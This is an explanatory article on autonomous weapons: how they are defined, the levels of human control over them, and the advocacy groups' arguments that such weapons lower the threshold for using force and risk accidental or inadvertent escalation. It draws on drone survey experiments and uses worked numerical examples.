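# Advocacy groups' case that autonomous weapons cause escalation and unintended harm, and what it means for making military AI robust

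## Autonomous weapons, the groups that oppose them, and the meaning of robustness

Once activated, an autonomous weapon uses sensor data to select and attack targets without further human action. Armed forces have used simple autonomous weapons for decades, mainly mines and the automatic guns that protect warships from missiles. Since the early 2010s, human rights organisations, AI researchers and humanitarian bodies have pressed governments to restrict the more capable ones now entering service. States have discussed such weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty whose members decide by consensus. In November 2026 they gave their experts two more years but did not agree to negotiate binding rules, Anews reported.

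Campaigners argue that autonomous weapons make governments more willing to use force, can escalate conflicts unintentionally, and fail in ways nobody can foresee. Militaries respond partly by testing the weapons, hardening them against interference and trying to make their AI dependable. The practical question for both sides is how much of the danger would remain if the weapons worked as their makers intend.

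### What counts as an autonomous weapon

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) explains how autonomous weapons work in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026). After a person switches the weapon on, its sensors measure heat, light, movement, shape, speed or radio signals. The weapon compares the readings with a "target profile", such as the infrared signature and speed of a type of military vehicle, and strikes when they match. The person who activates it therefore does not know specifically who or what it will hit, nor precisely where or when, as ICRC adviser Neil Davison explains in *What you need to know about autonomous weapons*. Most arguments about these weapons start from this gap between what the user decides and what the weapon later does.

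This definition doesn't require AI. A landmine meets it, and so does an active protection system, which shoots down rockets fired at a tank. The US Department of Defense's directive, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), uses almost the same definition, covering weapons that "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". The 2012 version used the phrase "human operator". Human Rights Watch (2023) noted that "human" had been removed, but the Department still defines an operator as a person, so the change made little difference.

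Organisations define autonomous weapons differently. *FLI's Position on Autonomous Weapons* (Jones, 2020), written for the Future of Life Institute, an organisation concerned with the risks of advanced AI, defines them by the absence of "meaningful human control". It leaves out missile defence because that targets missiles rather than people. The ICRC counts missile-defence guns as autonomous weapons, and also counts mines, which the US Department of Defense excludes from its directive. People who agree on the facts can therefore disagree about whether autonomous weapons have been in use for decades or armies have hardly begun to use them. The functional definition is more useful for judging risk because people can apply it without first deciding how much control is enough.

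A drone is not an autonomous weapon if a remote pilot picks the target and decides to fire, even if the drone flies itself or tracks a target the pilot has already chosen. Software that only recommends targets also falls outside the definition because a person must still act on the recommendation, although a person who approves every recommendation without checking it may add little judgment.

Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's June 2025 attack with small drones on airfields deep inside Russia, shows how thin these lines can be. According to *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, published by Just Security, operators chose the final groups of targets on their screens, while software on each drone could adjust the flight path after the radio link failed, rank targets by computer vision and detonate on impact. People had made the choice that matters for the definition,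 but much of what followed was automatic.

### Three levels of human involvement

Writers on the subject commonly sort weapons by what the human operator still does after launch or activation.

At the first level, a person approves each attack, which is known as having a human "in the loop". The Altius, a drone made by the American company Anduril, can recognise and track targets by itself, but an operator must make the final decision to engage, according to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive cited by Just Security. The Department of Defense calls weapons "semi-autonomous" if they engage only what an operator has selected. This category is a little wider than case-by-case approval, because an operator may select a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of tanks, though not a whole class, such as every tank of a given model.

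Just Security describes a hard case that this allowance leaves open. A brigade launches a swarm of drones at a tank formation that reconnaissance spotted twenty minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered for cover. If the drones then search the area for individual tanks that seem to belong to the original group, it is doubtful that a human selected those targets in any useful sense.

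At the second level, supervision, a human is "on the loop". The weapon chooses targets and fires while a person watches and can stop it. Phalanx, a radar-guided gun fitted to warships, works this way when it fires on incoming missiles in automatic mode. The Department of Defense requires that operators of supervised weapons be able to end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". It counts these weapons as autonomous because the attack goes ahead if nobody acts. It exempts them from senior review when they defend bases, ships or vehicles against sudden attack, provided they strike objects and not people.

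At the third level, nobody is involved after launch. Israel's Harpy, which dates from the early 1990s, is a loitering munition that circles over an area until it detects the signal of an enemy radar, then dives into the radar. Russia deployed a newer example, the V2U, in February 2025. Ukrainian intelligence called it autonomous, and it can reportedly use AI to find, select and strike targets where jamming has cut off radio control. Outsiders can rarely verify such claims. UN experts reported in 2021 on the use of the Turkish Kargu-2 drone in Libya, and some analysts concluded that it had attacked retreating forces autonomously, which its manufacturer disputes.

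The level depends as much on how a force uses a weapon as on the hardware. Just Security notes that Anduril has marketed the Altius as having an operator on the loop and that the drone can carry out a whole mission by itself, so design choices and operating procedure together keep it at the first level. Procedures can change faster than hardware. *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV in June 2026, revealed that a revision of American targeting doctrine, approved in April, anticipates systems in which AI starts actions and people monitor them. A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. The White House has also ordered a review of the 2023 directive, so its definitions may change.

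### Written rules and learned behaviour

Phalanx and Aegis, the American naval system that links a ship's radars to its missiles, are older systems that follow written rules. Engineers and crews set the conditions for firing in advance, such as the kind of object, its course, and the minimum speed at which it is closing on the ship. These systems can still hit the wrong thing, and the rules can be too crude for the situation, but an investigator can afterwards find the rule that applied and see why the weapon fired.

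In machine learning, by contrast, engineers show a model many examples, such as images with and without armoured vehicles, and an automatic procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers until its answers mostly match the labels. No one writes down what a vehicle looks like. The engineers can measure how often the model is right on images held back for testing, but they usually cannot tell from its numbers why it gave a particular answer, or confidently predict what it will do with a scene unlike any of the examples.

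Two worries about autonomous weapons are often conflated. The first is opacity, the "black box" problem, which exists even when engineers freeze the model before use. The second is that a weapon may keep learning after activation, so its behaviour changes during use. The ICRC considers both grave. It argues that using a weapon whose output users cannot understand, predict or explain is equivalent to firing blind, and that the concern is greater when the system's functioning changes during an attack. Its argument is strongest against weapons that keep learning, because a frozen model may be opaque and still have a measured error rate. Much of the dispute over testing is about how far such measurements can substitute for understanding.

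The good record that defenders claim for older systems comes from narrow conditions of use. According to the ICRC, militaries typically use autonomous weapons only against targets such as missiles, radars and warships, mostly where there are no civilians, and almost always with an operator supervising in real time. The exception it gives is mines, which have done serious harm to civilians. It sees these constraints loosening as militaries bring AI into targeting, develop swarms and widen the range of targets. Experience with a gun that shoots at missiles over open sea is little guide to how a drone that looks for vehicles in a town will perform, whatever software they run. *Problems with autonomous weapons*, by Stop Killer Robots, adds that even a simple system becomes harder to judge when it operates over a wider area or for longer, because more can change after activation.

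### The groups and their objections

Stop Killer Robots, the coalition at the centre of the campaign against autonomous weapons, formed in October 2012 and launched publicly the next year. By its own count, it now has more than 300 member organisations. The coalition wants a treaty, but *Killer Robots*, an article in a Georgetown University journal, says it does not oppose AI and autonomy on principle.

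Human Rights Watch, a co-founder of the coalition, produces much of the coalition's legal research with Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic. In *Making the Case* (2016), it answered sixteen of its critics' arguments and concluded that only a complete ban would be enough. By 2025 it was calling for a treaty to prohibit weapons that target people or that inherently operate without meaningful human control. Campaigners use that term to mean that people understand a weapon and its setting well enough to decide on its use and answer for it. Amnesty International also argues from human rights, but pays more attention to discrimination. Its *Stop Killer Robots* warns that facial and voice recognition often fail with women, people of colour and people with disabilities.

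The Future of Life Institute, founded in 2014 to reduce large-scale risks from technology, treats autonomous weapons as an early test of whether governments can cooperate over AI. It also fears that large numbers of cheap drones could become weapons of mass destruction. It is the most explicit of these groups about which military uses of AI it accepts. Jones listed missile defence, support for human decisions and better discrimination between legitimate targets and civilians, which could reduce casualties.

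The International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a small association of academics in robotics, philosophy, law and arms control, took up the issue in 2009, before the coalition existed. Two American organisations work on autonomous weapons as one subject among many. The Electronic Frontier Foundation defends civil liberties in digital technology, especially privacy and free expression, and Americans for Responsible Innovation lobbies in Washington for AI legislation. A label such as "the campaigners" therefore covers people who would disagree about much else, including how much military AI is acceptable.

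The ICRC, easily confused with the robot arms control committee because of its initials, does not belong in this list. The Geneva Conventions give it specific tasks, such as visiting prisoners of war, and it stays neutral so that all sides will give it access. It bases its work on weapons on what it describes as its mandate to promote and strengthen international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war. The wider International Red Cross and Red Crescent Movement says in *Towards a Movement position on autonomous weapons* that it first appealed to states about these weapons in 2013, asking them to consider the humanitarian impact. The ICRC now recommends binding prohibitions and limits that overlap heavily with what the coalition wants. But it argues mainly from existing law and accepts that some autonomous weapons can be used lawfully under strict constraints.

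Three concerns in the groups' own publications bear on conflict and unintended harm:

- Replacing soldiers with machines may make military action more acceptable at home and so, Stop Killer Robots argues, make conflict easier to enter.
- The speed and scale at which autonomous weapons can operate bring a risk of accidental and rapid escalation, according to Jones (2021), in *10 Reasons Why Autonomous Weapons Must be Stopped*.
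- Interactions between learned software and a changing battlefield make the weapons' behaviour extremely difficult to predict, as Jones also contends.

The claims about escalation and unintended harm concern consequences, so evidence can in principle support or undermine them. Better engineering may not answer the groups' other objections. One of these is about dignity. Stop Killer Robots holds that a machine that sorts people by sensor data and then attacks them treats them as objects, and this objection would apply even if the machine never made a mistake.

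The legal objection is more mixed. International humanitarian law requires attackers to distinguish fighters from civilians, and not to attack when the expected civilian harm would be excessive relative to the military advantage. Human Rights Watch conceded in 2016 that sensors and processing would probably improve, but doubted that a machine could read human intention from a tone of voice or a gesture, partly because programmers must instruct machines in advance. That is much truer of written rules than of learned behaviour, so this part of the case is now weaker. Its other legal argument, that weighing civilian lives against military advantage is partly an ethical judgement, has held up better, because greater accuracy does not settle who should make that judgement.

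Human Rights Watch argued that autonomous weapons create an accountability gap because a weapon cannot form criminal intent, a commander who neither ordered nor foresaw a particular strike is hard to convict, and American law largely shields manufacturers who build to government specifications. More predictable weapons would narrow the gap somewhat, since it is fairer to hold commanders responsible for outcomes they could foresee, but they would not change manufacturers' legal protection.

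### What robustness means

Robustness is a system's ability to keep working as intended in unfamiliar conditions and under deliberate interference. A robust target-recognition model would still work in fog or in a country missing from its training images, and would not mistake a painted decoy for a tank. Defence robustness work is the research, testing and certification meant to make military AI robust. The Department of Defense requires weapons that contain AI to be resilient "in real-world settings and against adversarial attacks and spoofing". Spoofing is the use of false signals to deceive a system.

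A robust weapon works "as intended" by the people who build and use it, so it can serve an unwise or unlawful attack as reliably as a justified one. The Department does not promise to eliminate failures, which it defines broadly to include human error, jamming and unexpected situations in battle. It asks developers to reduce the probability and consequences of unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while the weapon still does its job, and it states that this does not mean seeking the lowest possible risk by never engaging targets.

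## Do autonomous weapons make force easier to use?

Campaigners argue that a government able to send machines instead of soldiers will use force more readily. Governments judge whether an attack is worthwhile partly by how many of their own soldiers they expect to die. A weapon that reduces those expected deaths may therefore lower the threshold for using force, even if it never malfunctions, because attacks that a government would once have rejected may start to seem worthwhile.

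The argument has four premises:

1. Risk to a state's own soldiers restrains its leaders from using force.
2. Autonomous weapons reduce that risk.
3. Leaders will therefore use force more often.
4. The harm done by the additional attacks outweighs the soldiers' lives saved.

People can accept most of this argument and still reject its conclusion. For example, a supporter of armed intervention to stop massacres might agree that leaders will use force more often and see that as a good thing.

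### From the 2015 letter to the present campaign

In July 2015, AI and robotics researchers released the *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (Future of Life Institute, 2015) at a conference in Buenos Aires. It now has more than 34,000 signatures. The letter gives one sentence to the argument that replacing soldiers with machines reduces casualties for the owner but thereby lowers the threshold for going to battle. The signatories offered this as one example of the many arguments for and against autonomous weapons, and based their own case on the danger of an arms race. News coverage made the threshold claim more prominent. Common Dreams (2015) reported that the signatories expected more frequent battles and a greater loss of civilian life, which the letter does not state explicitly.

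The letter excluded cruise missiles and remotely piloted drones. That exclusion weakens the threshold argument, since these weapons also keep the attacker's soldiers out of danger.

The idea also came from outside the campaign groups. *Fully autonomous weapons*, by Reaching Critical Will, the disarmament programme of the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom, reports that the UN Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial executions warned the Human Rights Council that states would be more likely to enter armed conflicts if they expected fewer military casualties. In *To Preserve Our Humanity, We Must Ban Killer Robots*, the programme's director, Acheson (2018), developed the point using armed drones. Drone operators sit thousands of miles away and face no immediate retaliation, so war becomes less dangerous for the side that has drones and arguably more dangerous for everyone else.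 Acheson expected the threshold for using force to fall furthest when the other side has no equivalent weapons, and suggested that citizens give less attention to a war when no bodies come home.

Campaigners currently differ in how confidently they make this claim. Jones, writing for the Future of Life Institute in 2021, cautiously wrote that the expense and loss of life in war have "arguably" sometimes discouraged it, and that cheap weapons that are easy to use in large numbers "may" weaken that restraint. Because Jones counts money as well as lives, the argument could apply even to a government that cares little about its soldiers. Stop Killer Robots argues from experience that states have already used armed drones to kill in situations where they would not have used force before. Its page for soldiers, *Military and killer robots*, states without qualification that sending machines in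 place of troops lowers the threshold for conflict.

AI researchers Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues (2024) give the most developed version of this argument in *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research*. They expect autonomous weapons to make limited clashes between states of similar strength more likely, with a risk that these grow into wider wars. When a strong state attacks a weak one, they expect the main effect to be less opposition at home to a war of aggression, because fewer of its own soldiers die.

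They also concede much to the other side by assuming that autonomous weapons will comply with basic military ethics and kill no more civilians than conventional forces do. They call this assumption optimistic, but argue that the weapons would be dangerous even if it held. They add that the danger grows as the weapons become more capable, which matters for whether making them more reliable would help.

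### A worked example

The figures below are for a hypothetical conflict. A government compares what it expects to gain from an attack with what it expects to lose, measuring both in the same arbitrary units.

| Situation | Expected gain | Casualty cost | Expected cost of retaliation | Net result | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soldiers carry out the attack | 50 | 60 | 0 | −10 | Reject |
| Autonomous weapons carry it out | 50 | 30 | 0 | +20 | Accept |
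| Autonomous weapons, with a 15% chance of retaliation costing 200 | 50 | 30 | 30 | −10 | Reject |

The first row tests whether risk to soldiers restrains leaders. A government indifferent to its soldiers' lives would ignore the 60 assigned to that risk and attack anyway, so autonomous weapons would not change its decision. In the second row, the drop from 60 to 30 represents the premise that autonomous weapons reduce the risk.

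The change from "reject" to "accept" illustrates the premise that leaders will use force more often. The decision changes only because the gain of 50 lies between the new cost of 30 and the old cost of 60. At either cost, the government would reject an attack worth 20 and accept one worth 80. How much more often a government uses force therefore depends on how many of its possible attacks are worth between 30 and 60.

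The third row tests the same premise by adding a possible loss unrelated to soldiers, in this case from retaliation. A 15% chance of losing 200 adds an expected loss of 30, so the attack is no longer worthwhile. With these figures, the same is true for any chance of retaliation above 10%.

But a government that sent soldiers would also risk retaliation. Adding the same 30 to the costs in the first row lowers the net result to −40, and the government would need a gain of more than 90 to justify attacking, compared with more than 60 if it used autonomous weapons. Fear of retaliation can therefore prevent a particular attack even though autonomy still lowers the threshold for attacking. Retaliation would cancel that effect completely only if autonomy itself made retaliation more likely or more damaging.

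The table cannot show whether the added harm outweighs the lives saved, because it includes only what the attacker cares about, which leaves out deaths on the other side.

### Whether soldiers' deaths restrain leaders

Political scientists use the term "casualty aversion" for the public's discomfort with losing soldiers. Walsh and Schulzke's US Army War College monograph, *The Ethics of Drone Strikes* (2015), reviewed the research and found considerable support for the idea that casualty aversion restrains democracies. Some studies show that citizens turn against wars with heavy losses, and others that leaders lose support as losses mount. The American withdrawals from Vietnam and Somalia fit this pattern. US forces had a significant military advantage in both countries, but American deaths in battle turned the public against staying.

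Other scholars think deaths matter less than this suggests. Christopher Gelpi, Peter Feaver and Jason Reifler found that Americans will tolerate casualties in a war they expect to win, and that this expectation matters more than any other consideration. Eric Larson of the research organisation RAND concluded in 1996 that the public hopes for wars with few or no casualties but is unlikely to demand them. Charles Hyde, in a paper for the Naval War College, called casualty aversion a myth but found strong evidence that politicians and senior officers believe in it. That belief is enough for the campaigners' argument, because a leader who wrongly expects a backlash will still hesitate to use force.

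Most of this research concerns democracies, much of it the United States. Autonomous weapons have less restraint to remove when a government can hide its losses or does not fear elections. Frank Sauer and Niklas Schörnig, whose work Walsh and Schulzke discuss, argue that drones appeal to democracies in particular because democratic leaders can lose office over casualties and democratic societies place a high value on their own citizens' lives. If they are right, the states most restrained from using force also have the most to gain politically from weapons that weaken that restraint.

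### What survey experiments on drones found

Armed drones are the closest thing to a test, since they already remove pilots from danger. Opinion polls alone are little help in explaining why people support drones. In 2014, during the American debate over action against the Islamic State group, a sizable majority favoured air strikes and far fewer favoured sending ground troops, which fits the threshold argument. But sending military advisers, who might work close to the fighting, was almost as popular as air strikes. In another poll, more people chose a combination of piloted aircraft and unmanned weapons than unmanned weapons alone. Walsh and Schulzke suggested that respondents were also judging which methods would work.

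To separate these reasons they ran an experiment in January 2015. They recruited 3,784 Americans through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and gave each person one of twelve mock news stories at random. Every story described a planned American attack in Yemen. The stories combined three kinds of attack, by drones, piloted aircraft or ground troops, with four goals:

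- attacking terrorists who had previously attacked the United States;
- punishing a state for threatening oil shipments;
- stopping mass killings;
- preventing the violent overthrow of a government.

About 300 people read each story. The drone stories stated that no American personnel would be at risk. In the stories about piloted aircraft, the target was thought to have no weapons that could hit the aircraft. The stories about ground troops did not say whether the troops would be in danger. Participants then estimated how many American casualties the attack would cause and rated their approval of it on a four-point scale from "strongly disapprove" to "strongly approve".

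As expected, participants predicted the fewest casualties from drone strikes and the most from ground attacks. They supported drone strikes more than ground attacks for all four goals. They also preferred drones to piloted aircraft, except when the goal was to stop mass killings.

The differences were small, and average approval stayed between "somewhat disapprove" and "somewhat approve" whatever the weapon. On a common scale, the effect of replacing ground troops with drones was about as large as the difference in support between men and women, and no larger than the difference between strong Democrats and strong Republicans. Walsh and Schulzke concluded that drones could tip the balance when the public is closely divided, but that unpopular wars would remain unpopular. In their 2018 book, *Drones and Support for the Use of Force*, they described the effects as "important but nuanced".

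Support also depended on the purpose of the attack, and was highest for attacks on terrorists, whichever weapon the story described. A leader who wants public backing may therefore gain from presenting an enemy as a terrorist threat, and drones are most useful politically when the leader can do so convincingly.

An early experiment described in The American Prospect found that people were noticeably more willing to use force when drones replaced soldiers, but that possible civilian casualties reduced support more than possible military casualties did. The sample was not random, so the result is weak evidence about Americans as a whole, but a separate study by Walsh, published in 2015, reached a similar conclusion. It also found that people seem less tolerant of civilian deaths when precision weapons cause them. Voters who expect accuracy may punish leaders for killing civilians even when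 no soldiers die, which would replace some of the restraint that the risk to soldiers used to provide. Other studies have found the public fairly indifferent to the suffering of foreign civilians, so this restraint may be weak.

Even the modest effect of drones on support for using force may be overestimated. McDonald and Walsh (2020), in *The Costs of Conflict and Support for the Use of Force*, point out that leaders choose weapons to suit the conflict. A person who reads that the government plans a drone strike may therefore infer, for example, that the conflict will be small or brief, and approve for that reason. The experiment would then measure support for small, brief operations as well as support for sparing soldiers.

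### From public opinion to decisions

A survey showing that voters would be more forgiving cannot establish that a government attacked for that reason. Elected leaders make the decision, and Walsh and Schulzke note that public opinion may have little influence on leaders who are determined to fight.

The historical record is hard to interpret for a different reason. The United States has used drones to kill suspected militants in countries with which it was not at war, and some scholars think drones lowered the threshold for using force. David Dunn wrote that it had become easier, politically and technically, to kill suspected terrorists than to arrest them. John Kaag and Sarah Kreps called drones a "moral hazard", meaning that people take more risks when others bear the consequences. But the drone campaigns grew while the United States regarded itself as at war with terrorists everywhere,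 and Walsh and Schulzke think that many of the trends critics blame on drones may be by-products of that wider policy. Nobody can observe whether, without drones, Washington would have sent fewer missions or used missiles and special forces for some of the same ones.

### How far drones can stand in for autonomous weapons

The evidence about drones concerns the effect of removing soldiers from danger, but making a weapon autonomous often adds no protection. A remote drone operator is already far from the battlefield, so letting the drone choose its own targets cannot make the operator much safer. In discussing their own results, Walsh and Schulzke note that more autonomous drones might change public support, but not by reducing expected casualties.

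Autonomy protects soldiers where remote control fails. Jamming can cut the link between a drone and its pilot, and radio signals travel poorly under water. In these conditions, a commander without autonomous weapons may have to send people or do nothing. Simmons-Edler and colleagues also describe armed ground vehicles intended for jobs that infantry do now.

Autonomy can also reduce the money and personnel needed to fight. Kratos, an American manufacturer, claims that it can build several hundred of its Valkyrie combat drones a year for $2 million to $5 million each, which is less than a conventional drone such as the Reaper costs. Jones points out that an army with twice as many guns needs twice as many soldiers to fire them, whereas one person could activate a swarm. These savings could lower the threshold for using force even if autonomous weapons did not reduce casualties. The survey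 experiments did not measure this effect because their questions were about casualties.

Some of the campaign's material weakens the premise that autonomous weapons reduce risk to soldiers. Stop Killer Robots warns that the weapons would react to their surroundings in unexpected ways and so endanger soldiers as well as civilians. On the same page, John MacBride, a retired lieutenant colonel, concedes that autonomous weapons might help soldiers survive if the enemy had nothing similar, but argues that once one side has them the other will too. If both are right, the weapons would save fewer soldiers than campaigners suppose when they make the threshold argument. That argument could then hold only if leaders overestimate how well the weapons would protect their soldiers. This is plausible, since leaders act on the losses they expect, but campaigners would need to argue for it.

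The public may also dislike autonomy itself, which would work against the effect seen with drones. In an Ipsos survey of 28 countries in 2020 and 2021, cited by Simmons-Edler and colleagues, about 61% of adults opposed fully autonomous weapons. India was the only country where a majority supported them. A newer survey of nine countries, *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), covered six military uses of AI, and fully autonomous lethal force was the least popular in every country. Yet average support fell below the midpoint of the scale only in the United Kingdom.

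That reluctance may not last in a crisis. In an experiment, the political scientist Michael Horowitz found that public support for autonomous weapons rises when they appear more necessary. He defended the experiment's design in *Building Social Science Knowledge on Public Attitudes and Autonomous Weapons* (2016), a post on the international relations blog Duck of Minerva. A critic replied on the same blog, in *How Not to Measure the Public Conscience* (2016), that Horowitz had told respondents about the benefits without asking about unwanted side effects or moral concerns. The critic compared this with research on nuclear weapons. In one experiment, Americans were more willing to use them when the stakes were high, but in a later version that mentioned harm to enemy civilians, the number of civilians greatly affected respondents' answers.

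Both could be right about how people respond. But a government asking for support in an emergency will stress necessity and is unlikely to mention the side effects, so Horowitz's design may be closer to what voters would hear. Results of this kind also call for caution because, according to Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, existing experiments have relied almost entirely on American respondents and often used "terrorist" targets, which may inflate approval.

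The drone experiments are therefore reasonable evidence that keeping soldiers out of danger makes force slightly more acceptable to Americans, but weak evidence about what autonomy adds to that effect. Autonomy's effect on a government's decisions probably depends more on the weapons' price and their ability to operate where remote control cannot reach than on a change in public opinion.

### Whether the added harm outweighs the lives saved

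Simmons-Edler and colleagues argue that more wars can mean more deaths overall, even if each war kills fewer people. In another invented example, a state fights ten wars, each of which kills 60 of its soldiers and 100 other people, for a total of 1,600 deaths. If autonomous weapons halve the state's own losses, each war kills 130 people. Twelve wars would then kill 1,560 people, slightly fewer than before, but thirteen would kill 1,690. The state could fight twenty wars before it lost 600 of its own soldiers, as many as it lost in the original ten.

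The more harm falls on other people, the fewer additional wars it takes to cancel the benefit. This supports the campaigners' concern about strong states attacking weak ones, because most of the dead in such wars are usually on the weaker side. But we cannot tell from the example whether autonomous weapons would lead to three extra wars in place of ten, or to none. Simmons-Edler and colleagues do not estimate the number, but they cite historical research suggesting that military dominance does not always bring stability and can increase terrorism and low-level conflict. The survey results suggest a small effect, and Walsh and Schulzke doubted that drones would do much to increase the number of wars.

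Autonomous weapons could also cause harm beyond deaths in the fighting. Simmons-Edler and colleagues expect that a country unable to kill an invader's soldiers would look for other ways to hurt the invader, including terrorism, assassination and attacks on civilians. Some of the risk could therefore shift from the invader's soldiers to their families. The researchers also fear that war crimes would be easier to hide, because fewer people would be present to witness and report them.

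Some philosophers regard a lower threshold for using force as an advantage. Zack Beauchamp and Julian Savulescu argue that states often refuse to stop atrocities because they don't want to lose soldiers in wars that bring them no benefit, and that remotely operated weapons would make such interventions easier. They also expect more restraint, since an operator who isn't in danger can hold fire when civilians are near. That restraint comes from having a person at the controls, so autonomous weapons would provide it only if their designers could make them equally careful.

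The experiment gave this view limited support. Participants preferred drones to ground troops for stopping mass killings, as Beauchamp and Savulescu would hope, but they preferred piloted aircraft to both. Walsh and Schulzke could not explain the result. In any case, whether additional wars do more harm than good depends on which wars they are. Weapons that make force easier to use do so for bad causes as well as good ones, and campaigners have reason to doubt that governments will use them mainly to protect civilians in other countries.

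### Protective technology, deterrence and limited strikes

Critics can object that any technology that protects soldiers makes force easier to use. Body armour and battlefield medicine do this, and hardly anyone wants to ban them. Participants in the 2015 experiment consistently preferred air strikes by piloted aircraft to ground attacks, and Walsh and Schulzke inferred that other ways of reducing risk to soldiers might raise support for force just as drones do. Democracies already have several other ways to reduce that risk, including guided missiles, special forces and private contractors.

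Campaigners can answer that the degree of protection matters, since armour leaves soldiers in danger while an army of machines could remove nearly all of them from it. Simmons-Edler and colleagues take this view. They recommend that states not send autonomous weapons into combat without a meaningful human presence on the battlefield, partly so that a state that attacks still puts some of its own soldiers at risk. The philosopher Bradley Strawser argues instead that armed forces have a duty to spare their people any avoidable danger. A minister who exposed soldiers to danger to discourage future governments from starting wars would struggle to defend the policy to the soldiers' families.

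This answer also applies to weapons that are not autonomous, which is a harder problem for the campaign. Remotely piloted drones already protect their crews completely, and the 2015 letter did not seek to ban them. Stop Killer Robots does not seek to ban weapons under meaningful human control. Yet Simmons-Edler and colleagues accept that the threshold would fall even if people kept strict control of the weapons, as long as machines replaced soldiers on the battlefield. A treaty that required human control would therefore leave much of this risk in place. The threshold argument supports limits on remote warfare in general at least as strongly as it supports a ban on autonomous weapons.

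Supporters of autonomous weapons also argue that they could prevent wars by making defence cheaper. A small country that could afford thousands of defensive drones might persuade a larger neighbour that an invasion would fail. In the worked example, this would reduce the attacker's expected gain or raise its expected losses, and either change could lead it to reject an attack it would otherwise have launched. Simmons-Edler and colleagues concede a version of this point, writing that if an aggressive power developed autonomous forces that nothing else could counter, other states might need such forces as a deterrent.

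Campaigners disagree about whether weaker states would have these weapons. Acheson expected that, in the near future, powerful states would use them against people with no equivalent means of fighting back. The 2015 letter predicted that the weapons would become as cheap and common as Kalashnikov rifles. Both could happen, with one-sided attacks at first and wide ownership later. Wide ownership would help defenders, but it would also let more governments and armed groups attack cheaply.

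Deterrence may also work less well against attackers who use machines. Metin Gurcan, another scholar whom Walsh and Schulzke cite, argues that aggressors who can fight without casualties are harder to intimidate. A defender who can destroy only drones can impose only a financial loss, which a rich attacker may accept. Cheaper defence is therefore most likely to deter when the attacker must eventually send people, for example to occupy territory.

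Much of the disagreement is also about whether "using force" means a single strike or a war, since the two have different thresholds. Daniel Brunstetter and Megan Braun suggested that drones could make large wars less likely and small uses of force more likely, because a government that can strike a few targets has less need to invade. The best evidence for the threshold argument concerns small uses of force. Stop Killer Robots titles its claim "Lowering the threshold to war", but its example is drones killing people away from active battlefields. Such strikes can do serious harm without amounting to a war, and if some of them replace invasions, total harm could fall.

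The distinction is less reassuring when the target can retaliate. A government may approve a limited strike because it thinks retaliation is too unlikely to matter, as in the second row of the worked example. If the true chance was 15%, it has taken a risk it would have refused had it judged the chance correctly. Whether the strike stays limited then depends partly on how the other side interprets it.

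## Accidental and inadvertent escalation

A conflict escalates when the fighting becomes more intense or spreads to new places. Strategists often picture this as a ladder. Herman Kahn's Cold War version had 44 rungs, from diplomatic protest to all-out nuclear war. How far a crisis escalates depends on how each side interprets the other's actions. *Wargame of Drones* (Lin-Greenberg, 2022) describes escalation as a series of actions and reactions in which leaders respond when they believe the other side has crossed a line.

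### Deliberate, accidental and inadvertent escalation

Escalation is deliberate when a government knowingly widens a conflict. It is accidental when an act nobody intended, such as a malfunction or a mistaken attack, widens the conflict. It is inadvertent when somebody intended the act but did not recognise that it crossed a line the other side cared about. More reliable weapons should cause fewer accidents, but they do much less to prevent inadvertent escalation, because an attack that crosses an unrecognised line is just as provocative when the weapon works perfectly.

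Real incidents can be hard to classify as accidental or inadvertent. Suppose an autonomous drone searching a border area for an armed group mistakes a neighbouring country's patrol for that group and kills six soldiers. The neighbour shells the drone's base in response. The shelling is deliberate, but the escalation is accidental because it began with an attack nobody intended. It may be accidental even if the drone did not malfunction. The commander intended the drone to attack anything that matched a target profile, and a loosely written profile could fit the patrol as well as the armed group.

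In another case, a commander orders a drone to destroy a neighbour's radar, and it does. The neighbour relies on that radar for warning of a nuclear attack but has never said so, and it now fears that a nuclear strike is coming. This is inadvertent escalation. A more accurate drone would not have prevented it, but an adviser who knew the neighbour's forces well might have.

Finally, suppose a government orders a strike on a neighbour's patrol and then claims that the drone malfunctioned. The attack is still deliberate, but only the attacker knows that, and the neighbour has to respond to what it believes. If it accepts the excuse, or pretends to, both governments can step back without embarrassment. But if it later discovers the lie, it will be less likely to believe the attacker after a real malfunction.

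### Why machines are harder to read

Autonomous weapons could make these misunderstandings more likely by shortening the time leaders have to decide. After a border incident, a government needs time to find out what happened, consult its advisers and contact the other side, but waiting is riskier if the enemy's forces can do serious damage in minutes. The US National Security Commission on AI, which Jones quotes in support of the Future of Life Institute's case, expected AI to speed up warfare and leave less time and space for de-escalation. This pressure exists even when people make every decision.

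The intent behind a machine's act can also be unclear. If an autonomous ship opens fire, the cause might be an order, a general instruction that nobody expected to apply, a software fault or enemy interference. With a human captain, the other side can usually assume that the shot was deliberate and ask whether the government ordered it. A December 2020 article from the Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese organisation, notes that people may not understand how their own machines reach decisions, let alone an opponent's. Armed forces can also add to the confusion on purpose. *U.S. Military Investments in Autonomy and AI*, from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, warns that using increasingly autonomous vessels for deception could be destabilising in a place as militarised as the South China Sea.

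Better engineering doesn't necessarily solve this problem. In the invented example below, a country's drones sometimes attack a neighbour by accident, and its government occasionally orders an attack and calls it an accident.

| | Original drones | Drones with a tenth as many accidents |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an accidental attack in a year | 9% | 0.9% |
| Chance of a deliberate attack in a year | 1% | 1% |
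| Share of attacks that are deliberate | 10% | 53% |

A neighbour that knows these figures and retaliates only when an attack is probably deliberate would forgive every attack by the original drones. It would retaliate for every attack by the improved ones, including accidents, which would be ten times rarer but more likely to start a conflict. A neighbour that retaliates for any attack, whatever the cause, would do so far less often after the improvement. Whether reliability reduces accidental escalation therefore depends partly on how willing the other side is to treat an attack as an accident.

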